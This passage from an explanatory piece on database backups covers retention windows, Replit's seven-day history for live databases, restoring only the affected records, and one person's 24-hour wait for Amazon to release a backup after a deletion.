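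If a company deletes its hourly backups after 24 hours and nobody notices a mistake for a week, every remaining copy will contain the error. A change log also has to go back far enough. According to *Data recovery*, Replit keeps seven days of history for live databases on one of its paid plans, so a customer who discovers a wrong record on the eighth day cannot use that history to correct it. A company could keep hourly backups for two days, daily ones for several months and monthly ones for a year. Restoring the whole database from a week-old copy would remove about 1,000 later invoices, so staff should use the old copy only to correct the affected records.

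The longest delay may be in getting hold of a backup. Grigorev's nightly test restores a database in 20 to 30 minutes, but after the deletion he waited about 24 hours for Amazon to find and release a copy. A company with a tested backup under its own control can start restoring as soon as it knows which state it needs.
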